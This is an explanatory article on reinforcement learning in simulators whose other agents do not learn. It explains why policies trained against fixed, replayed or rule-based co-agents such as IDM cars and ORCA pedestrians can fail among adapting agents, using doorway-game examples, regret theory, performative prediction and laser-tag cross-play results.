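# Training in simulators where other agents do not learn, and how the resulting policies fail among agents that adapt

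## Passive, reactive and adapting agents in a training simulator

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually favours the actions that earned more. Engineers use it to train robots, driving systems and software agents. Trial and error with a real car is slow and dangerous, so much of the training happens in a simulator.

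Most systems trained in simulators will have to work around others, as a delivery robot does with pedestrians and a driving system does with other drivers, so the simulator has to contain other agents too. Very often these agents do not learn. They are parked obstacles, replayed recordings or hand-written rules, and their behaviour does not change during training. People can adapt, however, and a driver who notices that a certain automated car always gives way can start cutting in front of it. A system that never met such a driver in training may handle her badly. The agent under training or test is called the *ego agent*, and every other agent in the same environment, human or machine, is called a *co-agent*.

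### One learner: the Markov decision process

The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$: in a driving simulator, the positions and speeds of everything on the road, plus the traffic lights. The ego agent takes an action $a$, such as braking. A transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$, and a reward function $R$ attaches a number to the step. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, nowadays usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards,

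$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of the same reward now.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through an example with a corridor of three cells. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the rightmost cell gives a reward of 1, all other moves give 0, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The value of stepping right from the middle cell satisfies $V = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V$, so $V$ is 0.8/0.82, or about 0.976.

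The 0.8 in that sum is a constant, and the theory needs it to be one. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, name stationarity as the key assumption of the model: transition probabilities and reward distributions do not change over time. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, relies on it. The algorithm keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and after each step it nudges the estimate towards what has just happened:

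$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The estimates converge on the true values if the learning rate is suitable and every state-action pair is visited infinitely often. But each estimate is roughly a running average over past experience, so it is unreliable if the environment has since changed.

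### Several agents: the Markov game

A Markov game, or stochastic game, extends the Markov decision process to several agents. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and *Fictitious Play in Markov Games with Single Controller* (2022) credits him with proving that two-player zero-sum Markov games always have an equilibrium in stationary strategies. Each agent $i$ has its own actions and its own reward. All agents act at once, and the next state is drawn from $P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$, where $a_i$ is agent $i$'s action and $a_{-i}$ lists the other agents' actions.

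Now fix the co-agents' policies. From the ego agent's side their choices become one more source of chance, like the slippery floor of the corridor, and the game turns into an ordinary decision process. Garrido-Merchán gives the transition probabilities of this induced process as

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Big(\prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)\Big)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

The formula averages the game's transition probability over every combination of actions the co-agents might choose, weighting each combination by its likelihood. Rewards are averaged in the same way. Any single-agent method then applies, and the best policy in the induced process is a best response, meaning a policy that earns the most against those particular co-agents.

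Suppose the corridor has a second agent instead of a slippery floor. With probability 0.8 it steps aside and the ego agent's step succeeds, and with probability 0.2 it blocks the way and the step fails. The formula gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so the problem is the same as before, with the same value of 0.976. If the second agent then learns that blocking increases its reward and steps aside only half the time, the induced probability drops to 0.5 and the value of the middle cell to 0.5/0.55, about 0.909. The corridor's dynamics, $P$, stay the same, but $\pi_j(a_j \mid s)$ changes whenever co-agents learn.

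Garrido-Merchán states that every run in which all the agents learn at once violates the proposition's hypothesis, so Q-learning's guarantee of convergence no longer applies. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with repeated rock-paper-scissors. If one player favours paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first adjusts to that, and the cycle may never end. A separate theory covers how a finished policy fails when its co-agents start to adapt.

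### The ladder of co-agents

Simulators differ in how much of $\pi_j$ they allow to vary. The table lists the options from the least responsive co-agents to the most responsive.

| Co-agent | Responds to the ego agent | Response rule changes | What the ego agent faces in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static obstacle | No | No | A stationary process |
| Log replay | No | No | A stationary process, if the state includes the time in the recording |
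| Fixed reactive rule | Yes | No | A stationary process |
| Frozen learned policy | Yes | No | A stationary process |
| Frozen population | Yes | No, though the partner varies | A stationary process in which the partner's identity is hidden |
| Co-agent that learns during training | Yes | Yes | A process that changes as training goes on |

In log replay, other road users repeat their recorded trajectories whatever the ego agent does. The sum in the formula reduces to a single term because each co-agent makes its recorded move with probability one. A frozen learned policy is a neural network from an earlier round of training whose weights no longer change. A frozen population is a set of such networks, from which the simulator draws a partner for each episode. The ego agent may have to infer from its partner's behaviour which one it has met, but the probability of meeting each one does not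 change.

At the lowest level, the most common arrangement is self-play, in which copies of the learning policy control the other agents. Papoudakis and colleagues trace it to TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program that trained against its own current network. Later systems, including Go programs, also store earlier versions of the network and pick each opponent at random from the current and stored versions.

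Self-play is also the name of a score. If $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ is the expected return when $\pi^1$ takes the first seat in a two-player game and $\pi^2$ the second, the self-play score of a pair is its return when the two policies that trained together play together. Cross-play splits the pairs up. For pairs from two separate training runs, $A$ and $B$, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define it as

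$$XP(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(\pi_A^1, \pi_B^2) + J(\pi_B^1, \pi_A^2)\big].$$

A large gap between the two scores means that the agents rely on a convention, such as passing on the left. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if everyone follows it. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, recommend cross-play as an easy first check, since agents that cannot coordinate with other runs of their own training method are unlikely to coordinate with people.

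Those runs usually share one code base and differ only in their random seed, which might make the test too easy. To check, Wolski and colleagues trained 176 policies under 22 variants of the code for a single method, then discarded the 11 variants whose agents played poorly even with their own partners. Among the rest, cross-play scores averaged 4.89 between seeds of one variant and 4.85 between variants. The difference is not meaningful, though they tested only one game. Both partners in a cross-play test are frozen, however, so a good score shows that a policy can handle an unfamiliar partner but not whether it can handle one that learns.

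### Two standard rules for simulated traffic and crowds

Much simulated traffic is on the third rung, the fixed reactive rule. A standard choice for cars is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the gap $d$ to the car in front, and the closing speed $\Delta v$, which is the car's speed minus the leader's. *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, 2000) used the IDM to reproduce jams on German freeways.

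$$\dot v = a_{\max}\Big[1 - \Big(\frac{v}{v_0}\Big)^{\delta} - \Big(\frac{d^*}{d}\Big)^{2}\Big], \qquad d^* = d_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a_{\max} b}}$$

On an empty road, only the first two terms in the bracket matter. The car accelerates at up to $a_{\max}$ and eases off as it nears its desired speed $v_0$; the exponent $\delta$, usually 4, determines how late it eases off. The third term slows the car, and it grows as the actual gap falls below the desired gap $d^*$. The desired gap is the sum of a standstill distance $d_0$, the distance covered in a time headway $T$, and an allowance for closing in on the car ahead. This allowance depends on the comfortable deceleration $b$.

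Treiber and colleagues used a desired speed of 120 km/h, a headway of 1.6 seconds, a maximum acceleration of 0.73 m/s² and a comfortable deceleration of 1.67 m/s². With those values and a standstill distance of 2 m, a car travelling at 20 m/s with a 60 m gap to a leader at the same speed has a desired gap of 34 m and accelerates at 0.40 m/s². If the leader is travelling at 15 m/s instead, the desired gap rises to 79 m and the car brakes at 0.64 m/s². *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* (2008) explains that braking stays within the comfortable limit in nearly all situations but exceeds it when the gap becomes too small, which keeps the model free of collisions.

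The rule is still in use. A freeway simulation in *Beyond corridor averages* (2026) gives cars in every lane the same 3-second headway and the same acceleration limits, and takes desired speeds for each lane and time interval from measured traffic. The desired speeds change over time, but the changes are set in advance and don't depend on any simulated driver's experience.

For pedestrians a common counterpart is ORCA, short for optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, which Jur van den Berg and colleagues published in 2011. It works on velocities. Treat two walkers, A and B, as discs. The rule first finds all the relative velocities that would bring the discs into contact within a set time, perhaps a few seconds. If the walkers' current relative velocity is among them, the rule computes the smallest change $u$ that would take it to the edge of that set, and each walker makes half the change.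 Walker A, whose present velocity is $v_A$, must choose a new velocity $v$ such that

$$\big(v - (v_A + \tfrac{1}{2}u)\big)\cdot n \ge 0,$$

where $n$ is the direction pointing out of the set at that edge. If the pair needs a sideways correction of 0.4 m/s, each walker supplies 0.2. Every neighbour adds one such condition. Among the velocities that meet all of them within a speed limit, A takes the one closest to its preferred velocity, normally straight towards its goal. In a crowd so dense that no velocity qualifies, it takes the one that breaks the conditions least.

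ORCA assigns each agent half the correction needed to avoid a collision, on the assumption that the other agent follows the same rule. If a robot does not swerve, an ORCA pedestrian makes only half the necessary correction at first and the rest over later steps, as it reapplies the rule.

### Why a reactive co-agent is still stationary

Both rules respond to the ego agent without learning from it. If the ego car pulls in 60 m ahead of the IDM car in the example, at 15 m/s, that car brakes at 0.64 m/s², whether it is the first time or the ten-thousandth. It never starts closing the gap to keep others out, and it never learns that the ego car gives way to aggressive driving. Replacing log replay with IDM changes the induced transition probabilities, but they remain constant. Adding reactions to a simulator therefore does not remove the assumption that other agents never learn.

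An agent can have memory and still be stationary. Tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It responds to everything its opponent does, yet Hernandez-Leal and colleagues class it as stationary because its rule depends on past actions and not on the round number. Garrido-Merchán shows that a co-agent with finite memory still induces a decision process, provided the state includes the contents of that memory. If the ego agent cannot see those contents, the process is only partially observable.

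The same device could in principle handle a co-agent that learns, if its network weights are treated as its memory and its learning algorithm as a fixed rule for updating them. Garrido-Merchán lists this approach among the known responses to non-stationarity. It helps only if the ego agent has trained with learning co-agents for long enough to see them change, and a simulator full of IDM cars doesn't provide that training.

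### Why developers accept the assumption: nuPlan

If co-agents really do stay fixed, single-agent algorithms suffice, as Hernandez-Leal and colleagues point out. Fixed co-agents also have practical advantages, which nuPlan illustrates. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes this benchmark for the planning software of automated cars, built from 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. nuPlan is mainly for testing, though ScenarioNet has since connected it to reinforcement learning.

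nuPlan has three modes. In the open-loop mode the ego car follows the recorded human trajectory regardless of what the planner proposes, and the score measures how close the proposals come to the human's path. In the closed-loop non-reactive mode the planner steers the ego car while everyone else replays the log. This goes wrong quickly once the planner departs from what the human did, since a replayed car will run into an ego car that has slowed where the human kept going. The closed-loop reactive mode therefore starts the other vehicles at their recorded positions and speeds and hands them over to IDM, which cuts false collisions and lets scenes run longer.

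Pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded motion even in the reactive mode, because their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model" (Karnchanachari et al.). A simulated pedestrian therefore keeps to her recorded path even if the ego car has stopped across it.

Computing time strongly influences such choices. IDM needs one short equation per car, and Treiber and colleagues could already simulate about 100,000 vehicles in real time on an ordinary workstation. The nuPlan team also tried LaneGCN, a richer, learned motion-forecasting model. It predicted each vehicle's path separately, so the predicted paths could collide, and the team had to limit the number of simulated vehicles to keep running times acceptable.

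Log replay also makes tests repeatable. It recreates a scene almost perfectly, so two planners meet the same traffic and a difference in score comes from the planners. If the co-agents learned between tests, the score would depend partly on how much they had learned. Replay also uses real human movement, which is part of the case for training on it.

nuPlan's scores changed surprisingly little when the simulated traffic was made reactive. On a scale from 0 to 1, UrbanDriver, a neural network trained to imitate human drivers, went from 0.68 to 0.67. A planner that follows IDM went from 0.73 to 0.76, and the largest change among the four baselines was 0.05. These scores are averages over many kinds of scene, so they could hide larger effects in merges or at crossings. Karnchanachari and colleagues caution that the IDM planner, which scored best of the four in both closed-loop modes, may have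 an unfair advantage because the reactive traffic runs on a similar model.

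## Theory: why the best reply to a fixed agent can fail against a changing one

Two robots reach a doorway from opposite sides at the same moment, and only one can pass at a time. Each chooses Go or Wait before seeing what the other does. If one goes and the other waits, the one that goes earns 3 and the one that waits earns 1, since it gets through a little later. If both wait, neither gets through and both earn 0. If both go, they collide and each loses 10.

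| Payoffs (robot, partner) | Partner goes | Partner waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| Robot waits | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the partner in the simulator always goes. Go earns −10 and Wait earns 1, so training settles on Wait. Two robots trained this way will stand at the doorway forever, earning 0 each round. If the simulated partner always yields instead, Go earns 3 and Wait earns 0, so training settles on Go, and two of these robots collide. In both cases training has found the exact best response, so a larger network or a longer run would produce the same policy.

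If the partner goes with probability $q$, Go earns $3 - 13q$ on average and Wait earns $q$. The two are equal at $q = 3/14$, or about 21%. Below that, the best response is Go, and above it, Wait. If both robots go with probability 3/14, neither can gain by changing its policy alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The outcome is poor, since each robot earns only 3/14, about 0.21, a round, and they collide in 4.6% of encounters and both wait in 62%.

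A right-of-way rule does much better. If the robot coming from the right always goes first, each robot earns 3 about half the time and 1 the rest, an average of 2. Neither gains by breaking the rule, so this is an equilibrium too. But a robot can't learn this rule from a partner that always goes or always yields.

A robot could also protect itself against any partner by going with probability 1/14 in each round. Its expected payoff is (1/14)(−10) + (13/14)(1) = 3/14 against a partner that goes and (1/14)(3) = 3/14 against a partner that waits. No change in the partner's behavior can lower this expected payoff, but it is about a tenth of what the robot gets under the right-of-way rule.

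### Three separate defects

Training against fixed partners can go wrong in three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The ego agent may never learn that it can influence others. Suppose a real person at the doorway would stop on seeing the robot edge forward. A replayed person keeps walking whatever the robot does, so edging forward in the simulator only causes collisions, and the robot learns not to do it. Influence also works across encounters, since a person who has repeatedly met a robot that edges forward may start to wait for it. If the simulated agents follow a fixed reactive rule such as IDM, the ego agent can learn about influence within an encounter, but not across encounters.

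The ego agent may also learn to exploit behavior that other agents will not keep up. A robot that learned Go against a yielding partner earns 3 only while its partners yield, and training against a fixed partner does not test whether they have a reason to. In the doorway game, a partner that starts from scratch against a robot that always goes will learn to yield, because yielding earns it 1 and going earns it −10. The robot's policy fails when it meets a partner that has already learned Go elsewhere. In rock-paper-scissors, the advantage never lasts against a player that learns, because that player will abandon whichever move is being beaten.

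Finally, the other agents' behavior may drift after deployment, possibly for reasons unrelated to the robot. Suppose training partners go 20% of the time. Go earns 0.4 and Wait earns 0.2, so training settles on Go. If partners later go 25% of the time, Go earns −0.25 and Wait earns 0.25, so an increase of five percentage points is enough to make Wait the better choice.

Making the simulated partners reactive helps with the first defect but can worsen the second, because the ego agent can then learn to exploit their responses. Drift would remain even if the simulator perfectly modeled how people behave today.

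Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort the algorithms for changing opponents into five groups of increasing sophistication: ignore the change, forget old data, prepare replies to a few target types, learn a model of the opponent, and reason about what the opponent believes. A robot that forgets old data would notice, after a delay, partners going from 20% to 25%, but it would not find out that its partner yields under pressure, because none of its recent rounds contains pressure.

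### How much value a small shift can cost

The ego agent's loss can be bounded in terms of how much its co-agents change. Let $V$ be the value of a policy among the training co-agents and $V'$ the value of the same policy among the deployed ones. Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that no value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, and that in every state the co-agents' joint action probabilities shift by at most $e$ in total variation, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. For example, a partner that used to go 20% of the time and now goes 21% has shifted by 0.01.

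When probabilities shift by $e$, the average of a quantity with range $r$ changes by at most $e \times r$. The immediate reward has range 1, so it changes by at most $e$. The value of the next state has range $1/(1-\gamma)$, so after discounting it contributes at most $\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$. From the next state onwards the same discrepancy can arise again. If $\Delta$ is the largest difference between $V$ and $V'$ in any state, then

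$$\Delta \le e + \frac{\gamma e}{1-\gamma} + \gamma \Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, values range from 0 to 100. A shift of $e = 0.01$ gives a bound of 0.01/0.0001 = 100, which covers the whole range, so the bound is uninformative.

The formula is a special case of the simulation lemma, a standard result about policies that come from an imperfect model of the world. Part of its pessimism is slack, as Lobel and Parr (2024) show in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The derivation above lets each step misplace a fresh 1% of the probability, even after the total has passed 100%. Lobel and Parr track how far the two distributions over states still overlap, which after $t$ steps is at least $(1-e)^t$. In the present setting their bound becomes

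$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-e}{1-\gamma(1-e)},$$

which is about 50 for the same numbers. They also prove that no better bound of this kind exists. A robot example shows why. In training the robot earns 1 at every step. After deployment, its partners have a 1% chance at each step of wrecking it, and a wrecked robot earns nothing from that step on. The robot's value falls from 100 to 49.7.

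Both formulas compare one policy in two worlds. A developer may prefer to know how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy for the deployed world. Lobel and Parr show that this shortfall is at most twice the bound, and twice 50 is again the whole range. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvement has to come from changing what training optimises, since tightening the analysis further would gain little.

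The bound holds even if the deployed co-agents keep changing, provided they never move further than $e$ from their training behaviour in any state. Learning partners are unlikely to stay within that limit. They change most where they have most to gain, and a partner that switches from always yielding to always going has shifted by 1, the maximum. But the bound describes the worst case, and most small shifts reduce the payoff far less. In a single round at the doorway, a shift of one percentage point reduces the expected payoff by 0.13 for a robot that goes.

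### Policy regret: whose moves count as given

The bound concerns partners that change for any reason. If they change because of the ego agent, even measuring its performance becomes difficult. Learning theory usually measures performance by regret, the amount by which some fixed alternative would have beaten what the learner did. The standard version, external regret, holds the other side's moves as they were. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that this loses its meaning once the other side adapts, and they define policy regret instead. With $u$ for the robot's payoff, $a_t$ for its move in round $t$ and $b_t$ for the partner's, the two are

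$$\text{external: } \max_y \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(y, b_t) - u(a_t, b_t)\big], \qquad \text{policy: } \max_y \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(y, b_t^{\,y}) - u(a_t, b_t)\big],$$

where $b_t^{\,y}$ is the move the partner would have made if the robot had played $y$ from the start.

Suppose a partner opens with Go and then plays the best reply to the robot's previous move. If the robot waits for 100 rounds, the partner goes every time and the robot earns 100. Against those recorded moves, Wait is the best choice, since always playing Go would have caused 100 collisions and a loss of 1,000. But if the robot had always played Go, the partner would have waited after the first collision, and the robot would have earned 3 in each of the other 99 rounds, for a total of 287. The policy regret is 187, and it approaches 2 per round as the number of rounds grows.

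Log replay makes the same comparison as external regret. It measures how a new policy would have done against moves that other people made in response to a different driver. If the recorded driver always gave way, the other people in the log keep taking the gap, so giving way looks like the only sensible policy.

Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can achieve low external regret by making its alternatives look bad. The waiting robot does this without being designed to. Its partner learns from the waiting to go, which makes Go look disastrous for the robot.

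Minimizing external regret can also prevent cooperation. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0.2 a round for mutual defection and 0.6 for mutual cooperation. If both players drive their external regret per round to zero, their average play converges to mutual defection. Two tit-for-tat players get 0.6 each, yet their external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This is because external regret treats the opponent's moves as fixed, and defecting against a fixed sequence of cooperative moves would always have scored higher.

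Policy regret is the better measure, but no learner can keep it low against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that picks an action the learner has a positive probability of choosing in round one. If the learner chooses that action, its loss is 1 in every later round whatever it does. Otherwise, its loss in every later round is 0. The learner cannot undo its first move, so its expected policy regret grows in proportion to the length of the game, even though its external regret is zero throughout.

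The construction requires an opponent with unlimited memory. If the opponent remembers only the last $m$ rounds, a learner can succeed by committing to each action for a block of more than $m$ rounds. During the first $m$ rounds of a block, the opponent is still reacting to the previous block, but the remaining rounds show how it responds to the new action alone. For a learner with a finite set of actions, Arora and colleagues obtain policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 over a million rounds, or 0.01 per round.

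This guarantee applies to total payoff and does not limit the loss from any one experiment. To learn how the partner at the doorway responds to Go, the robot first has to collide with it. In a simulator with learning partners, the collision uses only computing time, but a robot among people cannot run this experiment.

### Two learners at once

The partners could also learn during training. The simplest way to do this is to give each agent a single-agent learning algorithm that treats the other agents as part of the environment. Papoudakis and colleagues cite Tan (1993) for the Q-learning version.

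Suppose two such learners meet at the doorway, each keeping one running estimate of the payoff for Go and one for Wait. At first both choose at random, so each faces a partner that goes half the time. Because Go then averages −3.5 and Wait averages 0.5, both robots switch to Wait. They still explore a little, so each goes in perhaps 5% of rounds. Go now averages 2.35 and Wait only 0.05, which makes the old estimates badly wrong. As new experience corrects them, both robots switch to Go, possibly at the same time, and collide until their estimates for Go fall again. The cycle may end by chance if one robot switches to Go well before the other. The second then faces a partner that goes, so it keeps waiting, and the pair has a working convention.

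So independent learning can succeed, but it lacks Q-learning's convergence guarantee, which requires a stationary environment. *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* (Laurent et al., 2011) gives formal conditions under which learning partners make the environment non-Markovian. An environment is Markovian for a learner if the present state and the learner's own action are enough to fix the probabilities of what comes next. They are not enough at the doorway, because Go has one likely result after ten rounds of collisions and another after ten rounds of waiting, though the doorway looks the same.

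*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) contrasts these independent learners with joint-action learners, which attach values to combinations of actions and estimate the partner's strategy separately. A joint-action learner at the doorway would store −10 for Go against Go, 3 for Go against Wait, and so on. These four values never go out of date, but the learner's estimate of how often the partner goes still can, so the problem is reduced but not removed. The learner also has to see what its partner did. The paper studies how the structure of the game, the exploration strategy and the visibility of others' actions affect which equilibrium the learners reach, and some of the equilibria are suboptimal.

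Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, list non-stationarity as one of five reasons why independent learners fail to coordinate. Another is alter-exploration, their term for the noise that one agent's exploration adds to the other's experience. In the doorway example, a partner whose policy is Wait, but which picks a move at random in more than 43% of rounds, goes more than 3/14 of the time. The other robot then finds Wait better than Go, so two robots that both explore this much can each conclude that waiting is best.

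### Longer games: which opponents a learner can cope with

The doorway game has one state and two actions. In a Markov game with many steps, the difficulty of learning against another agent depends heavily on what that agent remembers and how consistently it responds. Three papers together cover most of the cases: *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020), *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) and *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024). In the table, the learner has $A$ actions and plays $T$ episodes of $H$ steps in a game with $S$ states.

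| The opponent | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays one fixed policy that depends only on the current state | Finding a best response | As easy as a single-agent problem | Bai, Jin and Yu |
| Plays one fixed policy that depends on the episode so far | External regret | At least of order $\min(T, 2^H)$ in the worst case | Liu, Wang and Jin |
| Draws one of $H$ unknown fixed policies at random each episode | External regret | At least of order $\min(T, 2^H)/H$ in the worst case | Liu, Wang and Jin |
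| Remembers every policy the learner has used | Policy regret | Proportional to $T$ in the worst case | Nguyen-Tang and Arora |
| Responds by a fixed function to the learner's last $m$ policies ($m \ge 1$) | Policy regret | At least of order $\min(T, A^{HS})$ in the worst case | Nguyen-Tang and Arora |
| The same, and its response in each state depends only on what the learner does in that state | Policy regret | Order $\sqrt{T}$ is achievable | Nguyen-Tang and Arora |

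A bound of order $\min(T, 2^H)$ means that regret can grow linearly until the learner has played about $2^H$ episodes, which is over a billion for a 30-step episode. The hard cases resemble a combination lock, in that only one of $2^H$ sequences of choices earns the reward and nothing along the way indicates which one. An opponent with memory can create this problem even if its policy never changes.

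The random draw describes a frozen population, a common choice of training partners. In the worst case, which involves populations built to be difficult, the learner cannot identify the agent it has met in time to benefit. If simulated drivers differed mainly in how aggressively they merge, the learner could tell them apart within seconds.

Liu, Wang and Jin also show that external regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ becomes possible against any opponent if the opponent reveals its policy after each episode and the benchmark is the best fixed policy that depends only on the current state. The computation can still be prohibitive. A developer who owns the simulated co-agents can make them reveal their policies, but cannot get this information from pedestrians. Nguyen-Tang and Arora point out that disclosure does not in general help with policy regret, because the learner needs to know how the opponent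 would have responded to a policy the learner did not use.

The positive result in the last row depends on two strong assumptions, one of which is that the opponent adapts in a fixed way. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) states that, as a consequence, if the learner repeats one policy for $m$ episodes, the opponent settles on a response determined by that policy alone. The learner can therefore find out what each policy leads to by repeating it for long enough.

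The other assumption, which Nguyen-Tang and Arora call consistency, means the learner does not have to try all $A^{HS}$ policies. With two actions, ten states and ten steps, there are $2^{100}$. Under consistency, what the opponent does in a given state and step depends only on how the learner behaves in that state and step, so what the learner finds out from one policy also applies to others that share part of it. Nguyen-Tang and Arora defend this as natural for a self-interested opponent, but their defence is not entirely convincing. If the learner's car gives way to another driver at one junction, that driver may well cut in at the next, even though she has never met the car there. An opponent that plans ahead also breaks the condition, since its best move now depends on what the learner will do later. The theorem still holds if consistency is only approximate, but with an added loss that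 grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

### Retraining on the behaviour a policy causes

Developers often respond to change by releasing a policy, recording how people behave around it, and training the next version on the new recordings. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides a theory of this loop for predictive models such as credit scores. A bank that predicts default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The same structure applies to policies that change the behavior of the people around them.

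Let $\theta$ be the released model and $D(\theta)$ the distribution of data that results from its use. The model is performatively stable if it is the best model for $D(\theta)$, so that retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model $\theta'$ would do better on $D(\theta')$ than $\theta$ does on $D(\theta)$. The two can differ widely. Suppose a robot that waits at the doorway is released among people who learn. They learn to go, so waiting is the best response to the recorded behavior. The robot earns 1, and its policy is stable because retraining does not change it. A robot that goes would earn 3 once people had learned to yield, but the recordings do not show this. Retraining alone therefore does not make a policy account for its influence on people.

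Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

$$k < \frac{\mu}{\beta}.$$

Here $k$ is the sensitivity of the data, the most that $D(\theta)$ can move per unit change in $\theta$. Strong convexity, $\mu$, measures how sharply the training loss curves upwards around its minimum, and smoothness, $\beta$, measures how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $k\beta/\mu$.

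For example, suppose a robot's software estimates how often people go by minimizing squared error, for which $\mu$ and $\beta$ are equal. A higher estimate makes the robot wait more, which leads people to go more often. If their true rate is 0.1 plus half the estimate, the sensitivity is 0.5, below the limit of 1. Starting from an estimate of 0.8, successive retrainings give 0.5, 0.35 and 0.275, and the estimate converges to 0.2.

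The condition fails if the other agents respond abruptly. Suppose every robot in a building runs the latest release. A release that waits produces recordings of partners waiting, so the next release learns to go. That release produces recordings of collisions with partners that go, so the one after it learns to wait. Payoffs alternate between 0 and −10 for as long as the developer keeps retraining. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which the model alternates between 1 and 0, and they show that retraining can fail when any one of three assumptions is dropped (strong convexity, smoothness or low sensitivity). The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) confirms that there is no guarantee without all three. Neural-network policies generally lack strong convexity, so for most of these systems the theorem indicates which factors matter but does not guarantee that retraining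 will settle.

Keeping old data can help retraining converge. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) lets each retraining also draw on data from earlier releases, and proves convergence for a broader class of problems. Keeping old data would not help the robots in the building, however. If each release is the best response to all past recordings pooled together, as in fictitious play, the share of releases that go settles at 3/14. But each release either goes everywhere or waits everywhere, so the robots still never pass each other, and they lose 2.1 a round on average.

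Like the positive results for Markov games, the theory assumes that the others adapt in a fixed way. Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model produces the same data whenever it is released. But people who learned from an earlier release that robots give way, and still remember it, will not respond to a later release as if it were the first.

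## Game experiments: what happens when the training partner is replaced

Theoretical bounds are too wide to predict how much worse a policy will perform when its co-agents change, so researchers measure the drop. They usually train an agent with one partner, record the pair's score, then replace the partner and record the score again. Games suit this test because scores are exact and thousands of episodes take little compute.

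### Laser tag: partners from separate runs

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) replaced agents' training partners in a small laser-tag game. Two agents move around a grid, each seeing 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. An agent earns a point by hitting the other twice with its light beam, and the other then reappears at a starting place. Agents lose no points when hit, so the two scores add up to the number of successful tags in a 1,000-step episode.

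Both agents learned at the same time, each treating the other as part of its environment. Lanctot and colleagues repeated the training several times, changing only the random seed, and then let every first-seat policy play every second-seat policy for 100 episodes. If $\bar D$ is the average score of pairs that trained together and $\bar O$ the average score of pairs from different runs, the proportional loss is

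$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}.$$

They call the effect that it measures joint-policy correlation.

| Game and map | Trained together | Trained apart | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% |

(For the small3 map Lanctot and colleagues print a loss of 62.5%, but their two averages give 60.7%.)

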